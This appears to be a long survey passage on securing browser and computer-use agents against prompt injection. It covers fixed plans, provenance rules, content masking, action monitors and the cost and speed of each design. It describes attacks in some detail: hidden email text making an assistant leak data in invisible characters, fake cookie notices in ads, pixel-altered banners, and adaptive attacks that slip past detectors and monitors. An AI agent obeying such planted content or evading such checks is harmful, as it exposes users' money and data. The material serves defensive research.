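Suppose the user wants headphones that are comfortable to wear with glasses. The program then needs a quarantined model to read the reviews and check whether a pair qualifies. A reviewer can add text telling the model to answer yes, which is outcome manipulation because a human shopper would ignore it. A reviewer who lies about the fit can cause the same wrong answer with ordinary false content.

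Some content falls between the two. In one experiment in *Who Pays the Price?*, an agent running on GPT-5 had to choose the best of three packs of Diet Pepsi. The researchers added fake bestseller badges to the picture of the agent's least preferred pack, leaving the page's text and ratings unchanged. They compare this to prompt injection, but the badges could also mislead a person.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures how much such a cue is worth to a seller by raising the price of the product with the cue until the agent chooses that product only half the time. Running the same test on human shoppers would show how much of the effect is specific to agents.

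In the second case, Piet and colleagues describe an agent that approves a pull request (a proposed change to a software project) if a quarantined classifier finds the code valid. Text in the pull request can trick the classifier into wrongly classifying the code as valid. This is outcome manipulation because the approval was already in the program, though the false answer also selects which branch runs. The plan limits the agent to one unwanted approval, but if the code then becomes part of the project, it can do whatever the project's systems allow.

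In the third case, text hidden in the meeting notes changes the address, so the document meant for Bob goes to the attacker. This is outcome manipulation, but a human assistant might make the same mistake if the notes simply gave a false address.

A message can also do harm when it goes to the intended recipient. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant to reply to an email, not knowing that the sender is an attacker. Hidden text in the email could make the assistant search for additional sensitive information and encode it in the reply with characters the user can't see. A rule that checks only the recipient would let the reply through.

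### Two attacks on NOVA

Foerster and colleagues attacked their own system through advertisements. They assumed the attacker knew the user's task and could roughly predict the plan. This is a strong assumption, but plans for web tasks share many routines, and handling cookie notices is one of the most predictable.

The first attack placed a false cookie notice inside an advertisement. When the plan searched for the notice, the vision model returned a position inside the advertisement, and the agent clicked there, which opened the attacker's page. Other versions went through a harmless intermediate site or took effect later in the task. The attack always worked when the plan handled cookies much as the researchers' sample code did. It could fail when the plan searched only for real buttons and the advertisement's format didn't allow buttons.

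The second attack altered the pixels of a banner ad on drugs.com. The user wanted the site's natural products database, but the altered ad made the vision model choose a link to a particular drug and explain that the drug was a natural product. The agent clicked that link, which was genuine and outside the ad. A drug company could use this attack to draw agents to its product pages. The researchers demonstrated it on one page against UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an open model whose internal calculations they could use to design the banner. The result doesn't show how well the attack would work on a closed model.

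They also tested two checks, either of which stops the run if it detects an attack. The first uses another model to compare the proposed click with the page's DOM. This check can recognise a standard advertisement because the DOM labels it as one, but it fails when the advertiser can supply the advertisement's code, because the false notice then replaces the label.

The second check adds a model from a different company to compare the screenshot with the vision model's answer. This model struggled to tell false cookie notices from real ones. The pixel attack got past both checks, even when they were set to allow many false alarms, because the link was real and the explanation sounded plausible.

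| | DOM check | DOM check and second model |
|---|---|---|
| Cookie attacks detected | 6 of 10, standard advertisement | 5 of 10, advertiser's own code |
| False alarms on Chrome tasks | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| False alarms on other tasks | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The two detection figures come from different versions of the attack, so they don't show which check is better. The false alarms add up over as many as five attempts per task, and all those on Chrome tasks involved legitimate cookie notices. The samples are small, but both checks missed about half of the attacks and interrupted more than a third of the ordinary Chrome tasks.

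In October, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) reported a larger test in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*. They built STEER-Bench, a benchmark with 101 tasks ranging from bank transfers to changes in medication doses, and ran 74 of its attacks on both a ReAct agent and NOVA. The attacks succeeded 67 times against ReAct (90.5%) and 65 times against NOVA (87.8%).

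Fixing the plan made almost no difference because most of these attacks work through actions already in the plan. One group of attacks instead aimed to add an action outside the plan, and 89% of those that could run on NOVA succeeded. This is likely because a misdirected click can perform an action the plan doesn't describe.

### Rules for values, and why clicks resist them

CaMeL can stop some outcome manipulation by recording where each value came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe an extension that ranks values by origin, from most to least trusted:

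constant in the program < user's request < external tool < quarantined model

A value computed from several others gets the rank of the least trusted one:

rank(f(x, y)) = max(rank(x), rank(y))

If a quarantined model extracts Bob's address from a chat channel, the address gets the lowest level of trust. A rule can then forbid any call to send_money whose recipient or amount derives from untrusted content. CaMeL applies its rules when the program makes the call, while CaMeLoT can reject the plan before it runs. The rule checks only where a value came from, so it blocks the call whether the content contained a hidden instruction or a plain lie.

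The call click(640, 412) contains only two coordinates, with no recipient or amount to check. A vision model produces both coordinates from an untrusted screen, so a rule against untrusted values would block every click that relies on the model. A rule that allowed those values would not protect against misdirected clicks.

Rules about particular coordinates don't work either, because a click's effect depends on what is on the screen. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *ceLLMate* that restricting the agent's navigation tool was also ineffective, because an agent that couldn't go directly to Hacker News could still reach it by clicking a search engine result.

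Meng and colleagues' solution is to check the HTTP request that the browser sends after a click. A rule that limits Amazon purchases to $50 can apply to the request that places the order, wherever the button appears on the screen. The software needs a description of what each request does, and they hope websites will publish these descriptions.

COBRA, a system by Zingrillo and colleagues, combines such checks with a branching plan. Before the agent reads any page, the planner lists the destinations and values allowed in each branch, and separate software enforces the list. COBRA's developers designed a benchmark, STEER-Bench, to test these protections. COBRA blocked all 199 of its attack cases and wrongly blocked legitimate actions in 4 of its 138 harmless ones.

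COBRA also depends on descriptions of the sites. Without them, it can restrict which sites the agent contacts but not what the agent does there. In a test on WASP, COBRA without descriptions stopped all five attacks that sent requests to another site but none of the 14 that stayed on the same site. With descriptions, it stopped all 19. Two further attacks changed only the meaning of text in a permitted request, which COBRA's rules can't check.

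Prices can cause a similar problem. If a checkout request contains only item numbers, COBRA has to read the total from the screen, where an advertisement or a review may imitate it. The planner can also write the wrong rules. When Zingrillo and colleagues compared its rules with their own handwritten ones for 30 cases, the planner's were too strict in one case and too permissive in another.

Typed operations make rules easier to write because a call such as transfer(recipient, amount) identifies the action and its important values. CaMeL's rules can then apply to websites as they do to email.

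But rules about where a value comes from don't check whether it is true. The stock code in the headphones program always comes from the shop, so a rule against untrusted values would block every purchase. A weaker rule could cap the price at $200, which would stop the agent from buying a $2,000 pair but not the wrong pair at $150.

For some values, the agent can ask the user instead. COBRA does this before it starts if the request lacks something important, such as a delivery address. Zingrillo and colleagues tested 11 such tasks, each with a correct and a falsified record. When a simulated user supplied the missing value, the agent completed 10 of the 11 harmless tasks and no attacks succeeded. When the user told it to rely on the record, it stopped every time. This is safe, but the user has to look up the value.

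### How much damage a fixed plan allows

The worst outcome depends on what the plan can do and which values it takes from the page. If A is the set of page contents an attacker can produce, and h measures harm, the greatest possible loss from program P is:

L(P) = max h(P(d)), over all d in A

For programs built from typed operations, with no other limits on payments, the loss might vary like this:

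| User's request | Values taken from the page or email | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| "How much does this printer cost?" | The price | The user sees a false price |
| "Pay $120 to this account", with the number given | None | The payment fails |
| "Pay the $120 invoice in my latest email" | The account number | $120 goes to the attacker |
| "Pay the invoice in my latest email" | The account number and the amount | The attacker receives the user's whole balance |

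A plan made of clicks restricts an attacker less, because a wrong click may do something the planner never considered. Foerster and colleagues nevertheless argue that serious harm is harder to cause than a nuisance. An attacker can send the agent to their own site or make the task fail by deceiving the vision model once. To steal money, the attacker needs a logged-in user whose plan already includes a payment. Foerster and colleagues estimate that the attacker must also deceive the model at least twice, for example about the recipient field and the confirmation button. Stealing data requires a plan that both reads information and sends it somewhere.

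The STEER-Bench results suggest that one deception can be enough, rather than two. One group of attacks changed a value in an otherwise authorised request, and 96% of those that could run on NOVA succeeded. If the plan takes the amount from the page, an attacker may only need to falsify that number, because the agent will then submit it using the genuine confirmation button.

The main argument for fixed plans is that they limit the harm, which is still a clear improvement. An observation loop can be misled by the same false values and can also be hijacked. A user who asks an observation-loop agent for a printer's price may lose money if the agent is hijacked and has access to a bank account, while a typed program that only looks up prices can't make a payment.

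The counterargument is that people often want agents for consequential tasks such as buying things, paying bills and sending documents. Attackers can also choose where to place their content. A false account number in an invoice will mostly reach agents whose users have asked them to pay the invoice, so those agents' plans are likely to include a payment.

A fixed plan therefore protects users much better when their request involves no action that could cause harm than when they ask the agent to spend money or share data. When they do ask for that, safety depends largely on where the recipient and the amount come from.

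## Protecting an agent that keeps observing

Most websites have no typed API, and many tasks depend on what the agent finds along the way, so the companies that sell browser agents keep the observation loop and try to make it harder to hijack. The best argument for this compares the agent with an employee. People who work online regularly see phishing emails and false invoices. Their employers let them keep reading, but train them, filter the mail, restrict what each person can do and require a second signature on large payments. OpenAI wants users to trust its agent with their browser as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026) reports that the company now treats injections much like social engineering, in which an attacker deceives an employee.

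By this standard, an agent is worth using if attacks succeed rarely enough and do little enough harm. OpenAI calls prompt injection an open challenge and, according to The Decoder, admitted in December 2025 that it may never fully solve the problem. Anthropic says browsers are a difficult case because any page, advertisement or script can carry instructions, and an agent that follows them can do so many things. Gartner analysts have advised companies to ban AI browsers, according to ITPro.

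Thousands of agents may run the same model, so an attacker who finds text that works on one of them can expect it to work on many others. The comparison with an employee is weak on this point, because different people react differently to the same phishing email.

### Training the model to ignore embedded instructions

Model makers can show a model many pages with planted instructions and reward it for carrying on with the user's task. A related method, the instruction hierarchy, trains the model to prioritize the developer's and user's instructions over text from a tool. ITPro reports that OpenAI gave Atlas an "adversarially trained" model after an internal team of mock attackers found weaknesses. Training works on any site without labels, rules or documentation, and the agent still sees the whole page.

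Published results have improved quickly. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5's largest safety gains as an agent over Opus 4.8 were in resisting prompt injection. According to The Decoder, attacks on browser agents succeeded in none of the 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate could be up to 2.3% at 95% confidence, since 0.977^129 ≈ 0.05. That limit may not hold for real attackers, who search for text that works rather than choosing attacks at random.

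Tests that allow repeated attempts reveal more about a determined attacker. The Decoder gives the results of a general injection test by Gray Swan, and VentureBeat gives those for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface with extended thinking:

| Model and test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
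| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.0% |

The two tests differ, so the table doesn't measure progress from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5. Results also depend heavily on the setting. In a restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts without any safeguards.

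An attack's success also depends on how it reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct attacks on GPT-5.6 through the chat rarely worked, while attacks through tools and outside content, the kind browser agents face, worked more often. All these figures go out of date quickly. By November, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, whose system card again covers prompt injection (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

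The main objection to relying on training is that even a low success rate produces many victims when an attack is easy to repeat. If 1% of attempts succeed, a comment read by 10,000 agents would hijack about 100 of them.

### Detectors and action monitors

A detector is a separate model that scans a page for injected instructions before the agent reads it, while an action monitor checks what the agent is about to do. Companies usually combine such tools with training. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Anthropic's classifiers and Microsoft's use of Prompt Shields alongside a technique for marking untrusted input. Perplexity's BrowseSafe also proposes several layers of defence.

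Google's design for Chrome includes an unusual monitor, a second model that checks each of the agent's actions without seeing any web content (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026, *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*). If a product review led the agent to open the user's account settings while it was shopping for headphones, the second model would see the odd action without seeing the review.

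That isolation also prevents the monitor from checking whether the shop really requires the user to choose a colour or confirm an address first, so it must either allow the step unverified or interrupt legitimate work.

Anthropic tested several models in its Chrome extension with no safeguards, with its original safeguards and with improved ones. The adaptive attacker tried and combined many injection techniques that Anthropic already knew to be effective. PYMNTS reports an attack success rate of 1% and describes it as a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem. Safeguards helped less in the test of Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, where an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded more than half the time.

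### What happens when attackers adapt

A defence can look strong because the attacks used to test it weren't designed to beat it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) used attacks designed against specific published defences. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026), these attacks succeeded 100% of the time against a combination of the instruction hierarchy and StruQ, which trains a model to separate instructions from data. The 2026 paper also reports that twelve other defences that rely on a model's behaviour failed with similar ease.

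These results show that blocking every attack in a fixed set is weak evidence that an agent is secure. They don't show that current commercial agents would fail as badly, since the companies have trained newer models and added safeguards. Anthropic's adaptive attacker is a harder test than a fixed set, although an attacker that combines known techniques may miss one that a person would invent. Anthropic also employs human experts to attack its systems and takes part in public contests, which are closer to the tests in the 2025 study.

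### Asking the user to confirm

Many agents ask for permission before consequential actions. For example, GitHub's coding assistant Copilot Chat can read files in the Visual Studio Code editor without asking, but it asks before other tool calls. A permission request lets the user stop an agent whose model has already followed an attacker's instructions, if the user notices the problem.

The number of approval requests makes this difficult. Kolluri and colleagues tested browser agents that needed approval for every click, keystroke and change of page. On WASP's GitLab tasks, which only involve posting a comment or voting for a post, the agents needed an average of 2.9 to 3.7 approvals per task. Someone delegating twenty such tasks a day would face about sixty requests, nearly all for harmless actions. Kolluri and colleagues cite research on confirmation fatigue, in which people get used to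 security prompts and approve them without careful thought.

The prompt also has to describe the action in terms the user can judge, rather than as screen coordinates. Even a clear prompt such as "Send $120 to this account" may show an account number that an attacker supplied. Kolluri and colleagues warn that attackers may manipulate the information in the prompt, and suggest showing where each value came from.

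### Limiting sites and tools

Developers can also assume that an attacker will sometimes control the model, and limit what the agent can do. ceLLMate, by Meng and colleagues, restricts the agent by checking the HTTP request that follows each click. The check runs outside the model, so a prompt injection can't turn it off.

In Chrome's design, Agent Origin Sets limit the agent to data from sites relevant to the task and hide embedded pages from unrelated sites. This kind of limit would probably have stopped Brave's attack on Comet, because summarising a Reddit post doesn't require opening Gmail.

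Little evidence exists yet on how well these limits work in practice. Chow and colleagues considered comparing ceLLMate with Baya, but ceLLMate assumes that each website provides a policy, and the published version had none for the benchmark's sites. Google described its origin sets in December 2025, but when Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Chrome with Gemini in the following two months, the agent still read an embedded page from another site. Google may not yet have activated the protection in that version, or the browser may have classified the embedded page as relevant.

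Site limits also don't help when the whole attack takes place on a permitted site, as Zingrillo and colleagues found when they tested COBRA without descriptions of the sites.

### Tracking what the planner has read

Fides, Costa and colleagues' variable-passing system, treats the planner's context as trusted until the planner opens a variable that holds untrusted results. After that, it restricts what the agent may do.

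Fides also records who may read each piece of data. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Two rules use these labels. The first permits a consequential action only if the planner chose it in a trusted context. The second permits the agent to send data if every recipient is allowed to read it. A call that sends data needs to satisfy only one of these rules. If a call breaks the rules, the software blocks it or asks the user.

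Kolluri and colleagues say earlier tests made such systems look worse than they are. Researchers counted a task as failed if the protected agent needed any approval, but let the unprotected agent used for comparison act freely. In practice, a cautious company would make the unprotected agent ask for approval before each consequential action.

Kolluri and colleagues therefore introduced two measures of autonomy. Let v(τ) be the number of calls in a run τ that need human approval. The approval load adds v(τ) over all tasks that the agent completes. The completion rate with at most k approvals, TCR@k, is:

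TCR@k = (tasks completed with v(τ) ≤ k) / (all tasks)

Suppose an agent completes seven of ten tasks: four without approval, two with one approval each and one with five. Its approval load is 7, its TCR@0 is 40% and its TCR@1 is 60%. It completes 70% of tasks only if the user answers five approval requests in one task.

They also built Prudentia, a version of Fides whose planner knows the rules. The planner must justify opening a variable and list the calls it intends to make afterwards. On AgentDojo, using OpenAI's o3-mini, the results were:

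| Agent | Approval load | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop, asking before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| The same loop with labels and rules | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| Fides | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and completed 73.2% of tasks overall, while Fides needed 36.8 and completed 75.7%. The approval count includes only completed tasks, so an agent can lower it by failing more often, but the 2.5 percentage point gap in completion rates is too small to explain most of the difference in approvals.

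Part of the improvement comes from asking the user to vouch for content instead of approving each action. If the planner opens an email with ten to-do items that each require a consequential action, Fides has to request approval ten times. Prudentia can ask the user once to vouch for the email and then treat it as trusted. This saves nine requests but makes the single answer far more important, because a user who misses an instruction hidden in the email would give it the same authority as their own request.

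Prudentia also works in a browser. On WASP, the software replaced every post and issue description in the accessibility tree with a variable. No attack on Prudentia succeeded and the agent needed no approvals, while the ordinary loop at least began following the injected instructions in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site. Prudentia completed at least as many of the users' tasks as the ordinary loop with every model and site, because injected instructions often distracted the ordinary loop. However, commenting and voting don't require the planner to read anyone's post, so the test doesn't cover the cases in which Fides has to choose between reading and acting.

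All these results assume correct labels and a user who approves legitimate actions and rejects malicious ones. The rules also don't catch mistakes the planner makes without any prompt injection, such as misunderstanding the request.

### Masking parts of the page

On most web pages, the agent needs the buttons and menus but can't trust the comments beside them. Untrusted Content Masking, a system by Nikolić and colleagues, replaces each untrusted region with a placeholder, labelled "review" for example, before the agent sees the page. The agent can still search, sort and navigate in an ordinary observation loop.

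When the agent needs information from a hidden region, it sends a quarantined model the region's identifier, a question and the required type of answer (yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list). To find headphones that are comfortable with glasses, it could ask whether each reviewer complains about pressure on the frames. The software makes a fresh call to the model for each region, so a hostile review can falsify only the answer about itself.

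The method assumes an honest site owner and correct labels. Nikolić and colleagues labelled GitLab, Reddit and Booking.com by hand, using only 15 to 30 rules per site. They also had a model write the rules from each page's structure, after removing all the text so that no injection could influence the result. They report that the model found every group of untrusted elements on Reddit but missed about 7% on Booking.com and about 10% on GitLab. The agent would see anything an attacker posted in the missed elements, so automatic labelling doesn't yet support a guarantee.

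Chow and colleagues compared masking with Baya on GitLab, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both agents:

| | Masking | Baya |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed, out of 154 | 116 (75.3%) | 143 (92.9%) |
| Successful attacks, out of 48 | 0 | 0 |

Masking was tested only on GitLab because it needs rules for each site, and the published code had none for the other sites. Baya also needs preparation for each site, and writing a complete API takes much more work than writing 30 labelling rules.

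The difference in task success probably comes more from Baya's API than from the masking. In the same study, an unprotected agent that used only the browser completed 64.9% of the GitLab tasks, fewer than the masked agent. That comparison is also imperfect, because the masked agent could take 120 steps and the unprotected one only 30. The attack results don't show which design is safer, because these 48 attacks also failed against the unprotected agent when it ran on Claude.

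Nikolić and colleagues separately tested masking against strengthened versions of WASP's attacks, and none succeeded. The planner never reads the attack text, so better-worded attacks are not the main threat to this design. In a harder test, Nikolić and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls the quarantined model's answers, and they found ways to make the agent act on the wrong GitLab project or issue. Masking doesn't prevent this kind of outcome manipulation.

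Fixed answer types also rule out some ordinary requests. An agent can't answer "What new feature is this issue requesting?" with a number or a yes or no. For these requests, Nikolić and colleagues let the quarantined model return text if the user approved it first. The agent then matched the unprotected one on GitLab, but it relied on the user to spot an attack.

### A small program for each step

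In *Secure-CUA*, Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) combine masking with fixed programs. They point out that masking hides the text but doesn't control how the planner uses the quarantined model's answers. A fixed program controls this, but the model that finds buttons on the screen may still read hostile content.

They demonstrated the second problem on Foerster and colleagues' design. The task was to vote for a forum post, and the plan correctly called a vision model to find the upvote button. Injected content made the model return the position of another post's downvote button, and the agent clicked it in four of five runs. This attack differs from branch steering because the plan took the intended branch throughout.

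Secure-CUA keeps the loop but writes a new program for every step. Suppose a shop owner asks the agent to copy a customer's review into a product's Description field, and the review contains an instruction to paste it into the Title field instead. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. The software masks the review.
2. The planner looks at the masked page and writes a short program that fetches the review as text and types it into Description.
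3. An interpreter runs the program, and a quarantined model retrieves the review.
4. Another model finds the Description field on the masked page.
5. The software inserts the review's text and carries out the action.

The planner then sees the new page, with the copied review still masked, and writes the next program. The review determines what the agent types but not which field it types into. Unlike Untrusted Content Masking, this design can handle free text without asking the user, because neither the planner nor the model that finds the field reads that text.

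Choudhary and colleagues tested Secure-CUA on 400 WebArena tasks with three recent models, five times each. It completed 53.55% of the runs, compared with 55.12% for an ordinary loop and 13.17% for the design with one plan for the whole task. This suggests that most of the loop's usefulness comes from seeing the controls on each new page, which an agent can do without reading strangers' text. The results varied widely by model and site. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Secure-CUA beat the ordinary loop by 20.4 percentage points on the shop management site, but with Claude Opus 5 it fell behind by as much as 13.4 points on one site.

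The comparison may be unfair to the whole-task design, which always used the older GPT-5 to write its plans. Choudhary and colleagues also ran these tests without attacks. Their security claim relies on a proof that assumes the masks are correct, and they wrote the masking rules by hand. A test as demanding as the 2025 study would check whether the rules miss any regions and whether the quarantined model could return false information that would help an attacker.

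### When a fixed plan fails

An agent can also start with a fixed plan for the whole task and change its approach only if the plan fails. Piet and colleagues give three options for that case: halting, recompiling and switching to a restricted loop. The options differ in how much untrusted content reaches the planner.

Halting the program passes no information to the planner. Chow and colleagues suggest that if a program encounters a requirement it can't handle, the agent should explain the problem and let the user make a new request. This keeps the user in charge of the instructions, but the user has to be available.

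Baya recompiles a program from restricted error messages, without involving the user. Recompiling can correct how the program uses an operation, but it can't add an operation that the API lacks. A program may also fail after it has placed an order or sent a message, and running a new version from the start could repeat that action. Baya's documentation marks which operations only read data and which change the site, so a planner can tell which calls are safe to repeat.

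A restricted loop suits a task that depends on unfamiliar content. Nikolić and colleagues propose an "untrusted mode" in which the agent may see a hidden region but can no longer leave the page. If that makes the task impossible, the agent asks the user. Fides applies a similar restriction automatically, since the planner can no longer act without approval once it opens a variable.

The restrictions have to begin before the agent reads the untrusted content, as Dongol's proofs show for leaks. "Read-only" also has to exclude opening arbitrary web addresses, because an agent that can't press any buttons can still leak a secret by putting it in an address. A safer loop for finding the right headphones would stay on the shop's site, have no access to other tabs and return a product code. A fixed program could check the price and add the product to the cart. An injected review could still make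 the agent choose the wrong pair, but couldn't make it visit the user's bank.

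## Speed and cost

A language model has to process its whole prompt before producing any output. A single-shot agent does this once, while an observation loop does it on every turn, with a prompt that grows as the agent adds pages to its history. The loop is therefore usually slower and more expensive. But some agents that fix their plans before reading any page take longer than an ordinary loop, because their planning takes many model calls.

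### How a loop's input grows

Suppose that the base prompt (the instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request) has b tokens, each observation adds s tokens, and the agent takes n steps. If the agent keeps its whole history, the prompt at step k has b + ks tokens. The total over all n steps is:

nb + s·n(n + 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of n, because the model reads the first page n times, the second page n − 1 times, and so on. With b = 3,000, s = 5,000 and n = 10, the model in the loop reads 30,000 + 275,000 = 305,000 tokens. A single-shot agent that reads one page reads b + s = 8,000 tokens.

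Much of the loop's reading is repetition, which prompt caching can avoid. The software keeps the model's intermediate results for text it has already processed and computes only what is new. *Silent and Costly* (2026) explains that this works only if the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one. A loop that only adds to the end of its context meets this condition, and processes b + ns = 53,000 tokens in the example. On a local machine that reads 500 tokens a second, the three cases compare as follows:

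| Agent | Input tokens processed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Loop without caching | 305,000 | 610 seconds |
| Loop with caching | 53,000 | 106 seconds |
| Single-shot agent reading one page | 8,000 | 16 seconds |

Caching reduces the single-shot agent's advantage from a factor of 38 to less than 7. The last prompt still contains 53,000 tokens, which may exceed a small model's context window. If the agent deletes an old page to make room, the model has to reprocess everything after that page.

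Commercial providers charge roughly a tenth of the normal price for cached input. With 53,000 tokens at full price and the other 252,000 at a tenth, the loop's input in the example costs as much as 78,200 full-price tokens. That is 74% less than without caching, but still almost ten times the cost of the single-shot agent's input. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured similar savings of 41% to 80% for research agents using models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the wait for the first output token fell by only 13% to 31%.

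### What the sum leaves out

The formula counts only input tokens. A model reads many input tokens at once but generates output one token at a time, so each output token takes longer. A short list of clicks adds little to the total, but the model can take longer to write a long program with branches for every likely problem than to read a page.

The formula also leaves out the time the browser takes to load pages, which it has to do whichever design the agent uses. Winston, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent JIT Compilation for Latency-Optimizing Web Agent Planning and Scheduling*, timed the Browser-Use agent on 37 tasks. It took 122 seconds on average, and model calls accounted for 73% of that. The other 33 seconds or so would remain even if the model responded instantly, so speeding up the model alone could make this agent at most 3.7 times as fast.

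The model accounts for a smaller share of the total time on better hardware. In *Why Generate a Click?* (2026), ordinary web agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters needed about 0.4 seconds of model time per step on a GPU shared by three agents. Ten steps would take about four seconds of model time, and a user would notice slow pages more than the repeated inferences. The example's rate of 500 tokens a second is for a much slower machine.

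Finally, the sum assumes one call per turn. An agent that requests several pages in one turn needs fewer turns, and the browser can load the pages at the same time.

### ReWOO and LLMCompiler

In *ReWOO*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) derived a version of the formula for quadratic growth and proposed a way to avoid that growth. Their planner writes all the tool calls in one inference, using labels such as #E1 for results that don't exist yet. Software runs the calls and replaces the labels with the results. A model then reads all the results and writes the answer in a second inference.

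ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens than ReAct on average across six sets of questions, using GPT-3.5, and was slightly more accurate. The largest saving was on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Average token use there fell from 9,795 to 1,986. ReAct's prompt for that test contained six worked examples, which the model processed again at each of about five steps. On another set, with one example and fewer steps, ReWOO saved only 24%. Caching now removes much of the cost of reprocessing examples, so the difference in price would probably be smaller today.

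*An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2023) added parallel execution with a system called LLMCompiler. Its planner marks which calls depend on the results of others, and the software runs the independent ones together. On a film recommendation test that required eight separate searches, LLMCompiler cut the time from ReAct's 20.5 seconds to 5.5 and the cost by a factor of 6.7. On HotpotQA, where only two searches could run together, it was 1.8 times as fast as ReAct.

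A loop can get much of this benefit too. OpenAI had just introduced parallel function calling, which lets a model request several calls in one turn and then see the results. A loop using this feature finished the film test in 7.4 seconds, achieving most of LLMCompiler's speedup.

LLMCompiler was slower than ReAct on WebShop, the simulated shop, taking 26.7 seconds with GPT-4 compared with ReAct's 19.9, mainly because of the time it spent planning. It also opened all ten products that a search returned, while ReAct often chose before it had enough information. LLMCompiler bought the right product in 55.6% of tasks, compared with 35.2% for ReAct.

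### Compiled browser agents that are faster than a loop

More recent systems apply the same idea to whole browser tasks. Winston and colleagues' planner writes several candidate programs at once, checks each against descriptions of the site's tools, and runs the one with the lowest estimated cost. It averaged 11.7 seconds per task, about a tenth of Browser-Use's time.

Some of that gain came from the tools, which perform a whole operation such as adding an item to the cart. When Browser-Use received the same tools, its time fell from 122 to 80 seconds. The remaining difference, from 80 seconds to 11.7, came from removing the model call at every step. The gain also depends on the choice of model. Winston and colleagues' system was only 1.5 to 2.4 times as fast as a loop that used the same tools with the more capable GPT-5.4.

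A fixed program can still be slow. When the researchers ran the valid program with the highest estimated cost, the average time rose from 11.7 to 61.7 seconds, although a few very slow tasks account for much of the increase. The slow programs called a model more often, sometimes once for every item in a list.

In *ActionEngine*, Zhong, Faisal and colleagues (2026) tested a similar design on 655 WebArena tasks. A crawler explores each site beforehand and records its pages and the operations available on them. For each task, one small model call selects the relevant parts of this map, and a second writes the program. ActionEngine was 3.2 times as fast as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, working in a loop with the same model, and cost an eighth as much.

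### Why Baya is slower

Baya also writes its program before it contacts the site, but it is several times slower than the loops that Chow and colleagues compared it with:

| Agent | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct with browser only | 161,600 | $0.16 | 60 seconds |
| ReAct with browser and API | 672,800 | $0.34 | 87 seconds |
| Baya, earlier JSON version | 201,100 | $0.73 | 82 seconds |
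| Baya, current Python version | 1,370,000 | $0.70 | 327 seconds |
| Masking, GitLab only | 1,500,000 | $4.01 | 469 seconds |

Compilation takes most of the extra time because the coding agent needs many inferences to search the documentation, write the program and test it. Its history grows with each inference, much as an observation-loop agent's does.

Skipping the search would also be expensive. GitLab's documentation is about 1.8 megabytes, or 450,000 tokens at roughly four bytes each. That is more than the uncached ten-step loop in the earlier example reads in total.

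Planning in advance need not take five minutes. The JSON version was about as fast as ReAct with the API, but it completed fewer tasks than the Python version. It also cost slightly more than the Python version despite using about a seventh of the tokens, because prices differ between models and between input, output and cached tokens.

Baya's higher success rate doesn't make up for its cost either. Dividing the average cost by the share of tasks completed gives about $0.90 per completed task for Baya, $0.52 for ReAct with the API and $0.29 for ReAct with only the browser. These figures exclude the work of building the API for each site. Masking was slower still, probably because it had a higher step limit and used separate model calls to read the hidden regions.

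### NOVA and the price of calling the planner repeatedly

Foerster and colleagues counted the tokens that NOVA's planner and vision model used on 17 OSWorld tasks, with up to five attempts at each. NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens in total as the same agent without the defence.

That figure probably understates the extra time. Output rose about 35-fold, from 13,000 tokens to 456,000, and most of it was the plans, with their many fallback branches. The planner accounted for $3.90 of the $5.40 total cost of the 17 tasks. Adding both checks for deceptive screens raised the cost to $18.37 and the token count to 6.57 times that of the undefended agent.

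The researchers also built a version that follows Fides and calls the planner again after every action. It used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent and cost $76.07. This planner doesn't receive the screen's contents either, apart from yes-or-no answers about them, so the number of inferences explains most of the difference in cost between the two versions. The planner processes its growing history again on each of up to 70 turns.

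### Reusing a program

Piet and colleagues point out that a loop must work out the same route through a site every time, even when the task hardly changes. A stored program can skip that work. The headphones program, for example, could search for keyboards under $100 if it took the product and the price limit as inputs.

Let C be the cost of writing a program, r the cost of running it once, and a the cost of doing the task once with a loop. After N tasks, the program has cost C + Nr and the loop Na. As *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) explains, the program becomes cheaper when:

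N > C/(a − r)

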